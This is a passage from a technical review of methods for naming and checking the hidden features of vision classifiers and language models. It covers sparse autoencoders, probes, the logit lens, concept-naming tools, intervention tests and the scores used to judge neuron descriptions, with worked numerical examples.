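The first line is the encoder. It turns x into a code f, which has one value per feature and far more values than x has. The second line is the decoder, which multiplies each feature's value by that feature's direction, a column of W_dec, and adds up the results to get the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts the weights of both to lower the loss

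L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises large values in the code, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The loss does not use classes or words.

Suppose a layer has two units and an SAE has three features, with the directions (1, 0) for fur, (0, 1) for wheel and (0.6, 0.8) for grass. All the constants are zero. A patch has the activations (3, 4). The codes (3, 4, 0), which means fur and wheel, and (0, 0, 5), which means grass alone, both reproduce these activations exactly. With λ = 0.1, the losses are 0.7 and 0.5, so training favours grass. The penalty favours the code with the smaller total, which is a reasonable guess about what is in the patch, but here the guess would be wrong if the patch showed a wheel covered in fur.

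The penalty also makes the reconstruction slightly inaccurate. Lowering the grass value from 5 to 4.95 adds an error of 0.0025 but reduces the penalty by 0.005, so the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.4975.

SAEs have many variants. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest values of each code instead of using a penalty. A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct x from the first few features alone as well as from longer lists of features, which encourages the early features to be general.

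To find out what a feature stands for, researchers usually look at the image patches where its value is highest. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 features on a classifier of 70 aircraft families. The classifier's last feature layer has 768 values at each of 49 positions. For each of the 100 features with the strongest top patches, Sharma saved the 50 patches with the highest values and the photographs they came from.

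One feature responded mainly to the windows of business jets, another to the windows of airliners, and a third to the struts between the wings of biplanes. None of these is an aircraft family. Other features were harder to name. One responded mostly to rear landing gear and sometimes to the area around the engine, but only on the Boeing 737. "Landing gear" is too broad a name, and "Boeing 737" leaves out the part of the aircraft.

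### Networks that never had training classes

A network trained without labels is a useful test because it has no training classes that could explain its features. If people can still name features in its hidden layers, the meaning of those features can't come from training classes.

Beattie and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 features on DINOv3, a vision transformer that learned from images without labels. The SAEs saw 100 million patches from ImageNet photographs. The researchers then used a different set, ADE20K, in which people have outlined objects and surfaces, to check whether single features matched the labels. For each label they took the best feature and computed its average precision, which is high if the patches with the highest values are the ones that show the labelled thing. A label counts as found if its average precision is at least 0.3:

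| Method | Active features per patch | Reconstruction error | Mean average precision | Labels found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means clustering | 1 | 0.508 | 0.031 | 2.6% |
| Principal components (PCA) | 256 | 0.288 | 0.093 | 7.9% |
| Semi-non-negative factorisation | 256 | 0.298 | 0.088 | 7.9% |
| Standard SAE | 379 | 0.166 | 0.224 | 26.4% |
| Matryoshka TopK SAE | 64 | 0.207 | 0.389 | 57.6% |

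The SAEs had more features than PCA did, so one of their features was more likely to match a given label. This can't be the whole explanation, since k-means also had 16,384 clusters and did worst. Before the final test, Beattie and colleagues made limited use of the labels to choose among SAEs with different settings.

They also trained SAEs on 56,300 pictures of fish. Across ten labelled body parts, such as head, eye and dorsal fin, the mean average precision was 0.543. Parts that covered few patches were much harder to find, which is a drawback for anyone looking for something rare, such as an early sign of disease or a watermark in the corner of a few pictures.

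In a third experiment, they looked for features that distinguish two species of *Heliconius* butterfly that mimic each other. For each feature they computed

selectivity = 2 · |U/(n₁n₂) − 0.5|

Here U/(n₁n₂) is the share of pairs, one image from each species, in which the first species has the higher value. If this is 95%, the selectivity is 0.9. In all three pairs of subspecies, the most selective feature matched a trait that biologists already use, such as the fringe of the hindwing. Of the five most selective features, 60% to 100% matched such a trait. A co-author who is an expert on these butterflies judged the matches. For one feature, the top-ranked image of the second species was actually a mislabelled butterfly of the first.

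All of these were known concepts, and Beattie and colleagues say that finding unknown ones remains to be done. But the results are evidence against the idea that training classes give hidden features their meaning. DINOv3 had no class for "toilet" or "dorsal fin", yet an SAE found both in its activations.

Labels do seem to strengthen some features. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) compares DINOv2, an earlier network trained without labels, with a vision transformer of the same architecture trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. It tests whether the sign of a single value in the hidden vector, positive or negative, can pick out broad groups such as primates or furniture. At least one value did so with an AUC above 0.70 for 9 of 12 groups in DINOv2 and 11 of 12 in the classifier. The classifier also usually had more such values per group. For dogs, which account for 118 of the classes, the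 best AUC was 0.67 in DINOv2 and 0.76 in the classifier. Each AUC is the highest among all the values in the vector, which inflates the results for both networks.

SAEs find a few broad concepts more cleanly than single units do. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) looked for features in DINOv2 that cover a category broader than ImageNet's classes. By its measure, only 479 of the 491,520 SAE features, about one in a thousand, covered such a category almost completely, but none of the network's 61,440 original units did.

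Many explanation methods start from a class logit, and without one they need some other number to trace back. Between layers, Kowal and colleagues use the distance to a cluster centre. Another option is an SAE feature's own value, and the heatmap would then mark the pixels that activate the feature. A third is the similarity between the hidden vectors of two photographs. That heatmap would show what makes the network treat them as alike, which might be the grass around two dogs rather than the dogs. For CLIP, Kowal and colleagues used the picture's similarity to a sentence containing the class name, a number that still depends on the class.

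Some networks trained without labels provide a partial explanation by themselves. *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025) describes how the attention maps of the original DINO look much like outlines of the objects in the picture, although its training included no outlines. Such a map separates an object from its background without labeling either.

### Different settings and runs find different features

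A feature that an SAE finds may depend on the SAE as well as on the target network. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of SAE on three vision networks and three sets of images. They measured how well a short description predicts each feature's values. They divided each picture into 16 squares and had a captioning model describe each square. A language model read the captions for five pictures that strongly activate the feature, along with the feature's values, and named a concept. It then used that concept and the captions for ten other pictures, five of them random, to predict the feature's values for those pictures. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real values.

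The SAEs all reconstructed the activations well, accounting for 89% to 99% of their variation, but the average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. On DINOv2 with pictures from 100 ImageNet classes, the standard SAE scored 0.28, a TopK SAE scored 0.08, and a matching-pursuit SAE, which picks features one after another, scored 0.43.

TopK did worst in Chiaburu and colleagues' study, but the best SAE in Beattie and colleagues' study used TopK. Different settings probably explain much of this discrepancy. Beattie and colleagues kept 64 of 16,384 features per patch (0.4%), whereas about 20% were active in Chiaburu and colleagues' version. The two studies also measure different things.

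A low score doesn't prove that a feature has no clear meaning, since the captions may leave out what the feature responds to. Chiaburu and colleagues compared the language model with 16 people on two features, "branches" and "water". The model's scores and the people's scores had a correlation of 0.62 over 14 pictures, but with so few pictures the true figure could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87. Shuffling the captions reduced the average score to about zero, so the captions carry relevant information. More worryingly, the usual measures of SAE quality mostly didn't agree with one another or with this score.

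Repeating the training with different random starting weights can also produce different features. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to networks that solve physics equations, points out that infinitely many sets of directions can do equally well on reconstruction and sparsity. It paired the features of two runs as closely as possible, and the pairs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35, where 1 means identical directions. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports a similar problem in a language model and proposes linking the encoder's weights to the decoder's to reduce it. It also disputes an earlier remedy, the archetypal SAE, and attributes that method's apparent stability to runs that started from the same weights.

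Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. In their experiments, the features that recurred across runs carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The others had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text. Even these less stable features often came from the same small subspace in every run, and only their directions within it changed. For example, if the activations for wheels spread evenly over a plane, one run may divide them into "dark wheel" and "large wheel" and another into "car wheel" and "bicycle wheel". It would then be safer to report that the layer represents several kinds of wheel than to present either list as the correct one.

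An SAE also misses some of the variation in the activations, about 17% for the standard SAE in Beattie and colleagues' study. With an error that large, an SAE could completely miss a faint but important feature, such as the hard property in Lampinen and colleagues' small network.

### Language models and their vocabulary

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from a fixed vocabulary. It is therefore a classifier with tens of thousands of classes, and the vocabulary is its label set. The logit lens uses this list to read the hidden layers. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, give the formula:

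p = softmax(U h_l)

The vector h_l is the hidden state of one token after layer l, and U is the table of weights that the model applies after its last layer to score the vocabulary. Vilas and colleagues borrowed this step for image classes.

The vocabulary covers far more outside concepts than the names of ten animals do, including "fur", "wheel" and "grass". But the lens shows which tokens a state would favour as output, which can differ from what the state represents. For instance, a model may track whether a quotation is still open, and no single token means that. The lens also assumes that early layers use the same directions as the last one. If later layers change the "wheel" direction before U is applied, the lens will show the wrong word for wheel, or none, in the early layers.

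Esmaeilkhani and Latecki apply the lens to vision-language models. Each image patch has its own hidden state, so the probability of "cat" at every patch gives a map of where the model detects a cat. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki found that these maps worked worse on the newer Qwen2.5-VL than on LLaVA, and they attribute this to information moving from the image patches to the text tokens. They therefore retrain the model to raise the probability of "cat" at patches inside a box around the cat and lower it elsewhere. The new maps are sharper, but because they come from the retrained model, they can't show what the original represented.

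Phrases are also difficult. For "a woman in a blue shirt", the training handles "woman", "blue" and "shirt" separately and averages the results, so nothing in the calculation connects "blue" to "shirt".

Free text can express such connections. A language model can describe a feature after reading passages and the feature's value at each token, much as in Chiaburu and colleagues' tests on images. They cite an average score of about 0.15 for earlier descriptions of this kind in a language model, compared with about 0.65 for a model of proteins. A researcher can also insert a hidden state into a prompt and have a language model describe it directly. This needs no example passages, but the description may include details that are typical of the topic but were never in the state. A list of tokens from the logit lens is cruder, though it comes directly from the model's weights.

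### What remains for the naming step

*Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), a software library for explaining language models, separates learning concepts from interpreting them. The program first finds patterns in the activations, with an SAE or one of several older methods. The user can then interpret a pattern using the vocabulary tokens associated with it, the words or passages that activate it most, or a label written by a language model. These three descriptions of the same pattern may well conflict.

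Outside concepts are therefore mostly needed at this later step, when the features are named. Saini and Papalexakis took the feature names from superclasses, Beattie and colleagues relied on labelled parts and a butterfly expert, and Sharma named struts and windows by looking at patches.

Labeling features later still has a practical advantage. An SAE gives each feature it learns a number and a set of example patches, even if the feature matches nothing on a fixed list, so an auditor can at least see that there is something left to explain. An auditor who had never thought of watermarks could discover a watermark feature this way, provided watermarks appeared in enough pictures for the SAE to learn it.

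Some uses of a feature don't require a name. The selectivity formula ranks butterfly features before anyone knows what they are, and a researcher can set an unnamed feature to zero and measure how the logits change. This would let her predict the effect of removing the feature, which is a kind of understanding without outside concepts and counts against the strongest version of the claim that such concepts are indispensable. But to predict which new photographs will activate the feature without running them through the network, she would have to recognise what its examples have in common.

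## Whether an outside description is true of the network

Once a researcher names a feature "wheel", the name can be wrong, however plausible it sounds. A description is faithful if it is true of what the target network computes. An outside description may be unfaithful because the describing model supplied the meaning itself, or because the name fits only the reference images. The network may also represent the concept without using it, or the words may describe the photograph but not what drove the network's decision.

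### Meaning supplied by the describer

LaViSE, MILAN and CLIP-Dissect all depend on models that already know a lot about words or pictures. Such a model might produce sensible words whatever the target network contains. Yang and colleagues checked LaViSE for this by running it on a network with random weights. The table shows LaViSE's recall of the annotated concepts for both networks:

| Target network | Top 5 words | Top 10 words | Top 20 words |
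|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet | 0.226 | 0.302 | 0.373 |
| Random weights | 0.009 | 0.025 | 0.034 |

With five words, recall was about 25 times higher for the trained network. LaViSE's results therefore can't come entirely from its word vectors or from guessing objects that are common in the reference images. A method that always output "person", "tree" and "sky" would probably have scored about as well on both networks.

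The control doesn't show that every word is true of the trained network. LaViSE might detect a football from the network's features and add "stadium" from the word vectors alone. With random weights, it can't detect the football, so the control wouldn't reveal that kind of addition. A harder test would compare two trained networks with a known difference, such as one that relies on captions in the pictures and one that has never seen any. A faithful method should report "text" much more often for the network that relies on captions.

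Probes have a similar problem, because a probe learns from labelled examples and may learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed checking for this in language models by giving each word a random label and training the same kind of probe to predict it. The probe can succeed at this control task only by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If one probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on the control, and another scores 95% and 70%, the second is better evidence about the network despite its lower accuracy on parts of speech.

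A version of this control would also be useful for image classifiers. Suppose a probe on the ten-animal classifier can separate hoofed animals (horse, cow, sheep and deer) from the rest. We could train the same kind of probe to separate a random group, such as dog, cow, rabbit and snake. If it does equally well, the layer may record only which animal is in the picture, and "hoofed" may be just a name for four classes. Crabbé and van der Schaar's experiments with concepts such as loops in digits would have been stronger with this control.

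In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested language models with random weights and got a very different result from LaViSE's. They trained SAEs on the Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) and on copies with random weights. For 100 features from each SAE, a language model wrote a description, then used it to judge whether marked tokens in new passages activated the feature. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the random copies scored similarly to the trained models. Scores were near chance only when the researchers replaced each token's input vector with fresh random noise every time the token appeared.

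The descriptions of the random copies may well be correct. A token such as "dog" always enters the network as the same vector, and random layers can preserve enough of it for an SAE to find a "dog" feature. Heap and colleagues found that features of the random copies tended to respond to one or a few tokens in every layer, while features of the trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers. A high score shows that a description predicts when a feature is active, but not that the network learned the feature. Photographs of dogs, unlike copies of a token, differ from one another, which may be why LaViSE found so little in a random network.

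### The choice of reference images

A description drawn from examples may hold only for those examples. Suppose a unit responds to yellow and black. Its best name might be "goldfinch" if the reference set contains bird photographs, or "taxi" if it contains street scenes. Each name predicts the unit's activity on its own set but not on the other.

Ramaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, found that this happens with real networks. They explained the same network using different sets of concept-labelled images and got very different explanations. They recommend using a set that resembles the network's training data. This is sensible, but an auditor may not have the training data, and may want to know how the network responds to things missing from it.

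They also found that the concepts were often harder to learn than the classes they were supposed to explain. If a network recognises bathrooms reliably but its hidden layers barely distinguish taps from other metal objects, "it saw a tap" is a doubtful explanation for "bathroom", even if "tap" is the correct name for what the reference images show.

Language models can produce the same illusion. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined the sentences that most strongly activated neurons in BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. A neuron's top sentences could share an obvious theme in one collection of text and a different theme in another. The same happened with directions across many neurons, so studying directions instead of single neurons does not solve the problem. The researchers attributed the illusion partly to the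 narrow range of sentences in each collection and partly to the geometry of BERT's hidden vectors.

That a unit's name depends on the reference images is a good objection to any name based on one set, but it applies to class names too. FilTag, which tags filters with the classes that activate them most, would also give the yellow-and-black unit different tags with different images. The unit's response to a photograph doesn't depend on the other images in the set, so researchers can compare the top images from several sets on one scale. If goldfinches give the unit a value of 9 and taxis give it 8, a name that covers both is better than "goldfinch" or "taxi" alone. If taxis reach only 2, "taxi" was just the best match in a set with no images that strongly activate the unit.

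### Concepts a network holds but does not use

A probe can show that a concept is decodable, but testing whether the network uses it requires changing the concept's representation and observing the output. Ablation removes a feature, for example by setting a unit to zero or subtracting the hidden vector's component along a direction. Steering instead adds a multiple of a direction v to the hidden vector h, giving h + αv.

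In the small example network with units for fur, wheel, grass and text, a photograph of a furry animal beside a wheel and a sign might have the activations (1, 1, 0, 1). All three logits are 3, so dog, sheep and car each have a probability of 33.3%. A probe could read the wheel and the text equally well, but setting text to zero changes none of the probabilities. Setting wheel to zero lowers the car logit to 1 and raises the probabilities of dog and sheep to 46.8% each. Steering gives similar information about a feature absent from the photograph. Adding 1 to grass raises the probability of sheep from 33.3% to 57.6%.

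In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) tested whether BERT relies more on properties that are easier to read from its hidden vectors. To remove a property such as part of speech, they trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to read it from the vectors and deleted the directions the probe relied on. They repeated this until a new probe could no longer recover the property, then measured how much worse BERT had become at predicting words. Deleting many directions does some damage whatever they represent, so they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. How accurately a probe could read a property did not predict how much BERT needed it.

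In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) compared concept scores for image classifiers with the effect of hiding the concept in the picture. They fine-tuned three classifiers on photographs of celebrities, with "male" and "attractive" as classes, and three on the everyday scenes of COCO-Stuff. For each of 26 facial concepts and 103 scene concepts, they blacked out the region that showed it and measured how much the probability of a class fell, averaged over 100 images. TCAV's scores had only a weak rank correlation with these effects, between 0.19 and 0.32 for faces and between 0.03 and 0.12 for scenes.

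The low figures do not prove that TCAV is wrong. TCAV counts how often a tiny step towards a concept would raise a logit, while masking tests what happens when the concept is removed. Masking is also crude, since a black patch over a smiling mouth hides lipstick and teeth as well as the smile, and few training photographs contain black patches. But by the masking test, someone who takes a high TCAV score to mean that the prediction depends on the concept will often be wrong.

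Tokas and colleagues propose a method that also hides concepts, but it finds the region with an image-text model instead of human annotations. They report that it agrees with the masking results better than TCAV does, which is expected because their method is so similar to masking. They acknowledge this and report another experiment to address it. Their method needs only a model's output, so it also works on models without training classes, such as captioning models. Several of these tended to write about men when a picture contained a tie or a toaster, and about women when it contained a cake or a hair dryer.

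Removing one concept at a time can miss concepts that can substitute for each other. Suppose a dog-or-car classifier adds 2 to the dog logit for fur, 2 to the dog logit for floppy ears, and 1 to the car logit for a distant wheel. A photograph with all three gets 4 for dog and 1 for car. Removing either fur or ears leaves the dog logit at 2, so the label stays "dog". Removing both lowers the dog logit to 0, and the label changes to "car".

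To deal with this, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, search for sets of concepts. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose removal changes the prediction, so removing only part of it would not be enough. Here it is fur and ears together. An abductive explanation is a minimal set that preserves the prediction when all the other listed concepts are removed. Here there are two, fur alone and ears alone. There are 2ⁿ possible sets of n concepts, but the method makes the search much easier by assuming that when the network makes the original prediction, restoring a removed concept never changes it.

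On real images, keeping "harbour" was enough to preserve some predictions of "ship", and keeping "forest" was enough for some predictions of "deer". This is useful to an auditor because neither concept is the object itself. However, the test removes only listed concepts, so if the list contains nothing about hulls or masts, information about them may remain after every removal and continue to support "ship". The concept directions come from CLIP through a learned map between its vectors and the classifier's, and an error in that map could put the wrong name on a direction that does affect the output.

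A large intervention can push a hidden vector to a place that no photograph would produce, where the network's response may be poor evidence of its normal behaviour. A positive result is more convincing when the push is smaller and is compared with pushes of the same length in random directions. A negative result is harder to interpret, as with the many class pairs for which Herdt and Otero Baguer's pushes failed to change the label.

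If a concept can be decoded from a hidden layer but the network does not use it, an outside description that names the concept can still be true of the layer. The same description is false as an explanation of the network's output. This objection therefore limits what such a description can explain, but it does not show that class names are enough to describe the layer.

### Describing the decision instead of the photograph

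A description can be accurate about a photograph and still miss why the network labelled it as it did. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) gives an example in which a classifier recognised a cat and an earlier method, Text-To-Concept, explained the prediction with "cushions". Text-To-Concept maps the classifier's whole feature vector into CLIP's space and finds the nearest words, so anything prominent in the picture can become the explanation.

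Their own method, TEXTER, first uses Integrated Gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributes to the class logit and keeps the top six. It then generates a "concept image" that activates these six neurons as strongly as possible. Finally, it runs the concept image through the classifier, maps the resulting features into CLIP's space and selects the three closest phrases from a list. For the cat, one of these was "whisker spots".

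In transformers, single neurons were poor starting points for concept images. Yamauchi and colleagues ran the concept images for a vision transformer back through the network, and it gave them the class it had originally predicted only 11% of the time. Using SAE features instead of neurons raised this to 99%. For a ResNet-50, using an SAE lowered the figure from 92% to 83%. But a concept image can preserve the class without preserving much else. For the vision transformer with an SAE, the logits of the concept images and the original photographs had an average cosine similarity of only 0.44.

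TEXTER's wording is less reliable than its choice of neurons. Each list has 130 candidate phrases, 100 from a language model asked to describe the predicted class and 30 from an image-text model given both the photograph and the class. If a network recognised cats by cushions, the list would therefore still contain mostly things people associate with cats. TEXTER explained one network's prediction of a box turtle as "burrowing behavior", and two networks' prediction of a bird called a bee-eater as "pair bonding behavior". Yamauchi and colleagues take these as signs that transformers use context and relations. The simpler explanation is that the language model listed facts about how these animals behave, and CLIP selected the phrase that happened to be nearest.

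TEXTER's numerical comparison with Text-To-Concept is also weak. For ResNet-50, TEXTER's phrases matched the concept images with a CLIP similarity of 0.227, against 0.207 for Text-To-Concept's phrases and 0.205 for phrases chosen at random from the list. But TEXTER made the concept images and chose its phrases to match them, so it should score higher even if the phrases don't describe what the network relied on. A better test of the cat example would be to cover the cushions and the whisker spots separately. If the cat logit fell only when the cushions were covered, the older method would have given the better explanation.

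Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, bring in language at an earlier stage. CRAFT factorises activations into patterns and the amounts of each pattern, A ≈ UVᵀ, and leaves people to name the patterns. Language-anchored decomposition (LAD) fixes the amounts in advance. For each class, a language model proposes 25 phrases, such as "pointy ears" and "green eyes" for cats. CLIP then scores how well each phrase fits each position in each picture. These scores form the matrix S, and LAD looks for the non-negative directions W that give the best fit to

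A ≈ SWᵀ

Suppose CLIP scores one position 1 for "pointy ears" and 0 for "green eyes", and another position 0 for "pointy ears" and 1 for "green eyes". If the network's activations at these positions are (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3), LAD assigns the first vector to "pointy ears" and the second to "green eyes". It would do this even if the network was actually responding to dark fur at the first position. With thousands of positions, such a coincidence is less likely, but two things that usually appear together, such as ears and the fur on them, remain hard to separate. For a new photograph, LAD keeps W fixed and works out the amounts from the activations, without CLIP.

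Akash and colleagues tested the patterns by inserting the most important ones until the prediction returned and deleting them until it failed. They compared LAD with CRAFT and two other methods based on non-negative factorisation, ICE and FACE. Higher scores are better throughout:

| Method | Gives names | ImageNet, insertion | ImageNet, deletion | Scenes, insertion | Scenes, deletion | Eye disease, deletion |
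|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAD | Yes | 0.973 | 0.902 | 0.972 | 0.880 | 0.954 |
| FACE | No | 0.952 | 0.939 | 0.925 | 0.919 | 0.863 |
| CRAFT | No | 0.918 | 0.808 | 0.868 | 0.828 | 0.850 |
| ICE | No | 0.907 | 0.545 | 0.887 | 0.631 | 0.455 |

LAD does about as well as FACE, so requiring names does not seem to reduce performance much. When Akash and colleagues let the method learn the amounts instead of taking them from CLIP, the deletion score on ImageNet fell from 0.902 to 0.507. They conclude that language steers the method towards directions that matter to the classifier. But CRAFT and FACE scored well above 0.507 without any language, so the fall may be due more to that particular factorisation.

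None of these scores measures whether the names are correct. Swapping the labels "pointy ears" and "green eyes" after the fit would leave every number in the table unchanged. A useful control would fix S using phrases about an unrelated class, for example phrases about guitar parts for the cat class. If the deletion score stayed high, there would be little reason to trust the names.

LAD also gives each concept a percentage for a single photograph. This percentage is the concept's share of the reconstructed activations and does not measure the concept's effect on the class score. A feature can account for little of a layer's activity and still be essential to the output, as in Lampinen and colleagues' small network.

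*CE-FAM* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2025) names concepts without using classes. It found that the filter that best matched a concept varied from picture to picture, so its method combines many filters. It trains a small branch network to approximate CLIP's image vector from the classifier's activations. The similarity between the branch's output and CLIP's vector for the text "hair" gives a score for hair. CE-FAM then makes a Grad-CAM heatmap for that score instead of for a class logit.

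CE-FAM measures a concept's contribution to a class by taking up to 20 channels that matter most for the concept, replacing their values one by one with the layer's average, and recording how far the probability of the class falls. In one photograph, a ResNet-50 had mistaken an indigo bunting, a blue bird, for a goldfinch. "Yellow" had a large negative contribution to "indigo bunting", and covering the yellow regions of the photograph corrected the label. This is good evidence that the explanation was right for that photograph, because covering those regions changed the picture itself and did not depend on CE-FAM's choice of channels.

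The regions are often wrong, though. Kuroki and Yamasaki scored each region on a scale where 0 is what a random region would get and 1 is a perfect match with human annotations, and counted scores above 0.5 as hits. The table shows the share of hits when each method had to rely on its best candidate region:

| Target network | CE-FAM | CLIP-Dissect | WWW, another method that names filters |
|---|---|---|---|
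| ResNet-50 | 14.9% | 10.5% | 4.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 15.9% | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 19.3% | 1.3% | 1.7% |

CE-FAM performs best on all three networks but still misses more than 80% of the time. When the most accurate of four candidates was selected afterwards, it found 43.6% of objects in ResNet-50 but only 11.4% of colours, while CLIP-Dissect found 27.0% of colours. Kuroki and Yamasaki could check the contributions only by looking at examples, because no list of correct contributions exists. The channels for one concept may also carry other concepts, so masking the channels for "fish" could also remove "water".

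All three methods take their words from outside the classifier and return to the class to decide what matters:

| Method | Where the words come from | What the class is used for |
|---|---|---|
| TEXTER | A language model and an image-text model, with CLIP choosing among their phrases | Selecting neurons and prompting the phrases |
| LAD | A language model, with CLIP locating the phrases | Prompting the phrases and testing the patterns' effects |
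| CE-FAM | Any list of concepts, scored by an imitation of CLIP | Measuring each concept's contribution |

Measuring a feature's effect on a class and describing the feature with an outside vocabulary is a reasonable way to explain a decision. But these methods give a low score or no description to features that don't affect the chosen class, so they leave the rest of the layer unexplained. TEXTER and LAD also use the class to prompt for the vocabulary, which is therefore unlikely to include unexpected cues such as a copyright watermark.

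*Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues, 2026) defines concepts in the input instead of naming hidden features. Its method, DictXAI, represents a picture as a sum of predefined elements, such as edges at particular angles and positions, plus a remainder that makes the sum exact. The meaning of "an edge at 45 degrees" is therefore fixed before anyone looks at the network. One way to score an element is to subtract it from the picture and measure the change in the network's output. The method suits edges and the waveforms of heart recordings better than wheels, which vary in size, angle and position, and it doesn't describe what any hidden layer represents.

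### How researchers score descriptions

Most scores test whether a description predicts when a unit is active. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) puts 18 such scores into a common form. Each score compares the unit's activation on every input with a record of whether the described concept is present in that input. The record can come from human labels, a model such as CLIP, or generated pictures of the concept.

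They illustrate the problem with a unit that is active for pets and nothing else. Suppose there are 1,000 pictures, including five dogs, five cats and ten other animals, and the unit has the value 1 for the dogs and cats and 0 for everything else. The correct description is "pet", while "dog" is too narrow and "animal" too broad:

| Description | Share of active pictures that fit | AUC | Mean activation difference | IoU | Correlation |
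|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.50 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Pet | 1.00 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Animal | 1.00 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The share of active pictures that fit the description can't distinguish "pet" from "animal". AUC and the mean activation difference (the average activation with the concept minus the average without it) hardly distinguish "dog" from "pet". IoU and correlation are clearly highest for the right description.

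Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two sanity checks, modelled on Adebayo and colleagues' check for heatmaps. The missing labels test deletes half of a concept's labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow. The extra labels test adds labels to make it too broad. A reliable score should fall in both cases. Only five of the 18 scores fell in both: correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, IoU and the F1 score.

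Some of the most popular scores failed. In one common test, people see the images that activate a unit most strongly and judge whether the name fits. This measures only the first column of the table, which Oikarinen and colleagues call recall and Zhou, Khosla and colleagues called precision. The human ratings of LaViSE and CLIP-Dissect were of this kind. Gale and colleagues' butterfly unit would score very well on such a test, even with the monarchs it missed.

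Another common shortcut is to test a description on a few strongly activating inputs and a few random ones. This rarely catches a name that is too broad. Suppose a unit responds to 100 striped things among 10,000 pictures, and its name, "patterned", also fits 100 pictures that don't activate it. Five random pictures would include one of those about 5% of the time, so "patterned" would usually score as well as "striped". Oikarinen and colleagues found that even correlation, which passed their checks when they used all the inputs, failed with this kind of sampling.

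These results weaken some of the comparisons between naming methods. The *CoSy* benchmark, on which LINE did best, uses a form of AUC and the mean activation difference. LINE's high AUC is therefore weak evidence of whether its names are too narrow. Its low correlations in the separate test come from a score that passed both checks.

Language-model benchmarks use related scores. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the score used in SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs. A language model reads examples that activate a feature, writes a description, and uses it to predict which new passages will activate the feature. The score is the share of correct predictions, which depends heavily on how many of the passages activate the feature. If only 2% do, a model that always predicts "inactive" is right 98% of the time, so the score should be computed on a balanced sample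 or compared with the result of always predicting "inactive".

Oikarinen and colleagues present their checks as a minimum requirement. A score that passes them can still be distorted by errors from the model that labels the concepts, and its value depends on the reference images. The score also measures only what activates a unit, so a name could predict the unit's activation perfectly even if every weight leading out of the unit were zero and the unit had no effect on the network's output.
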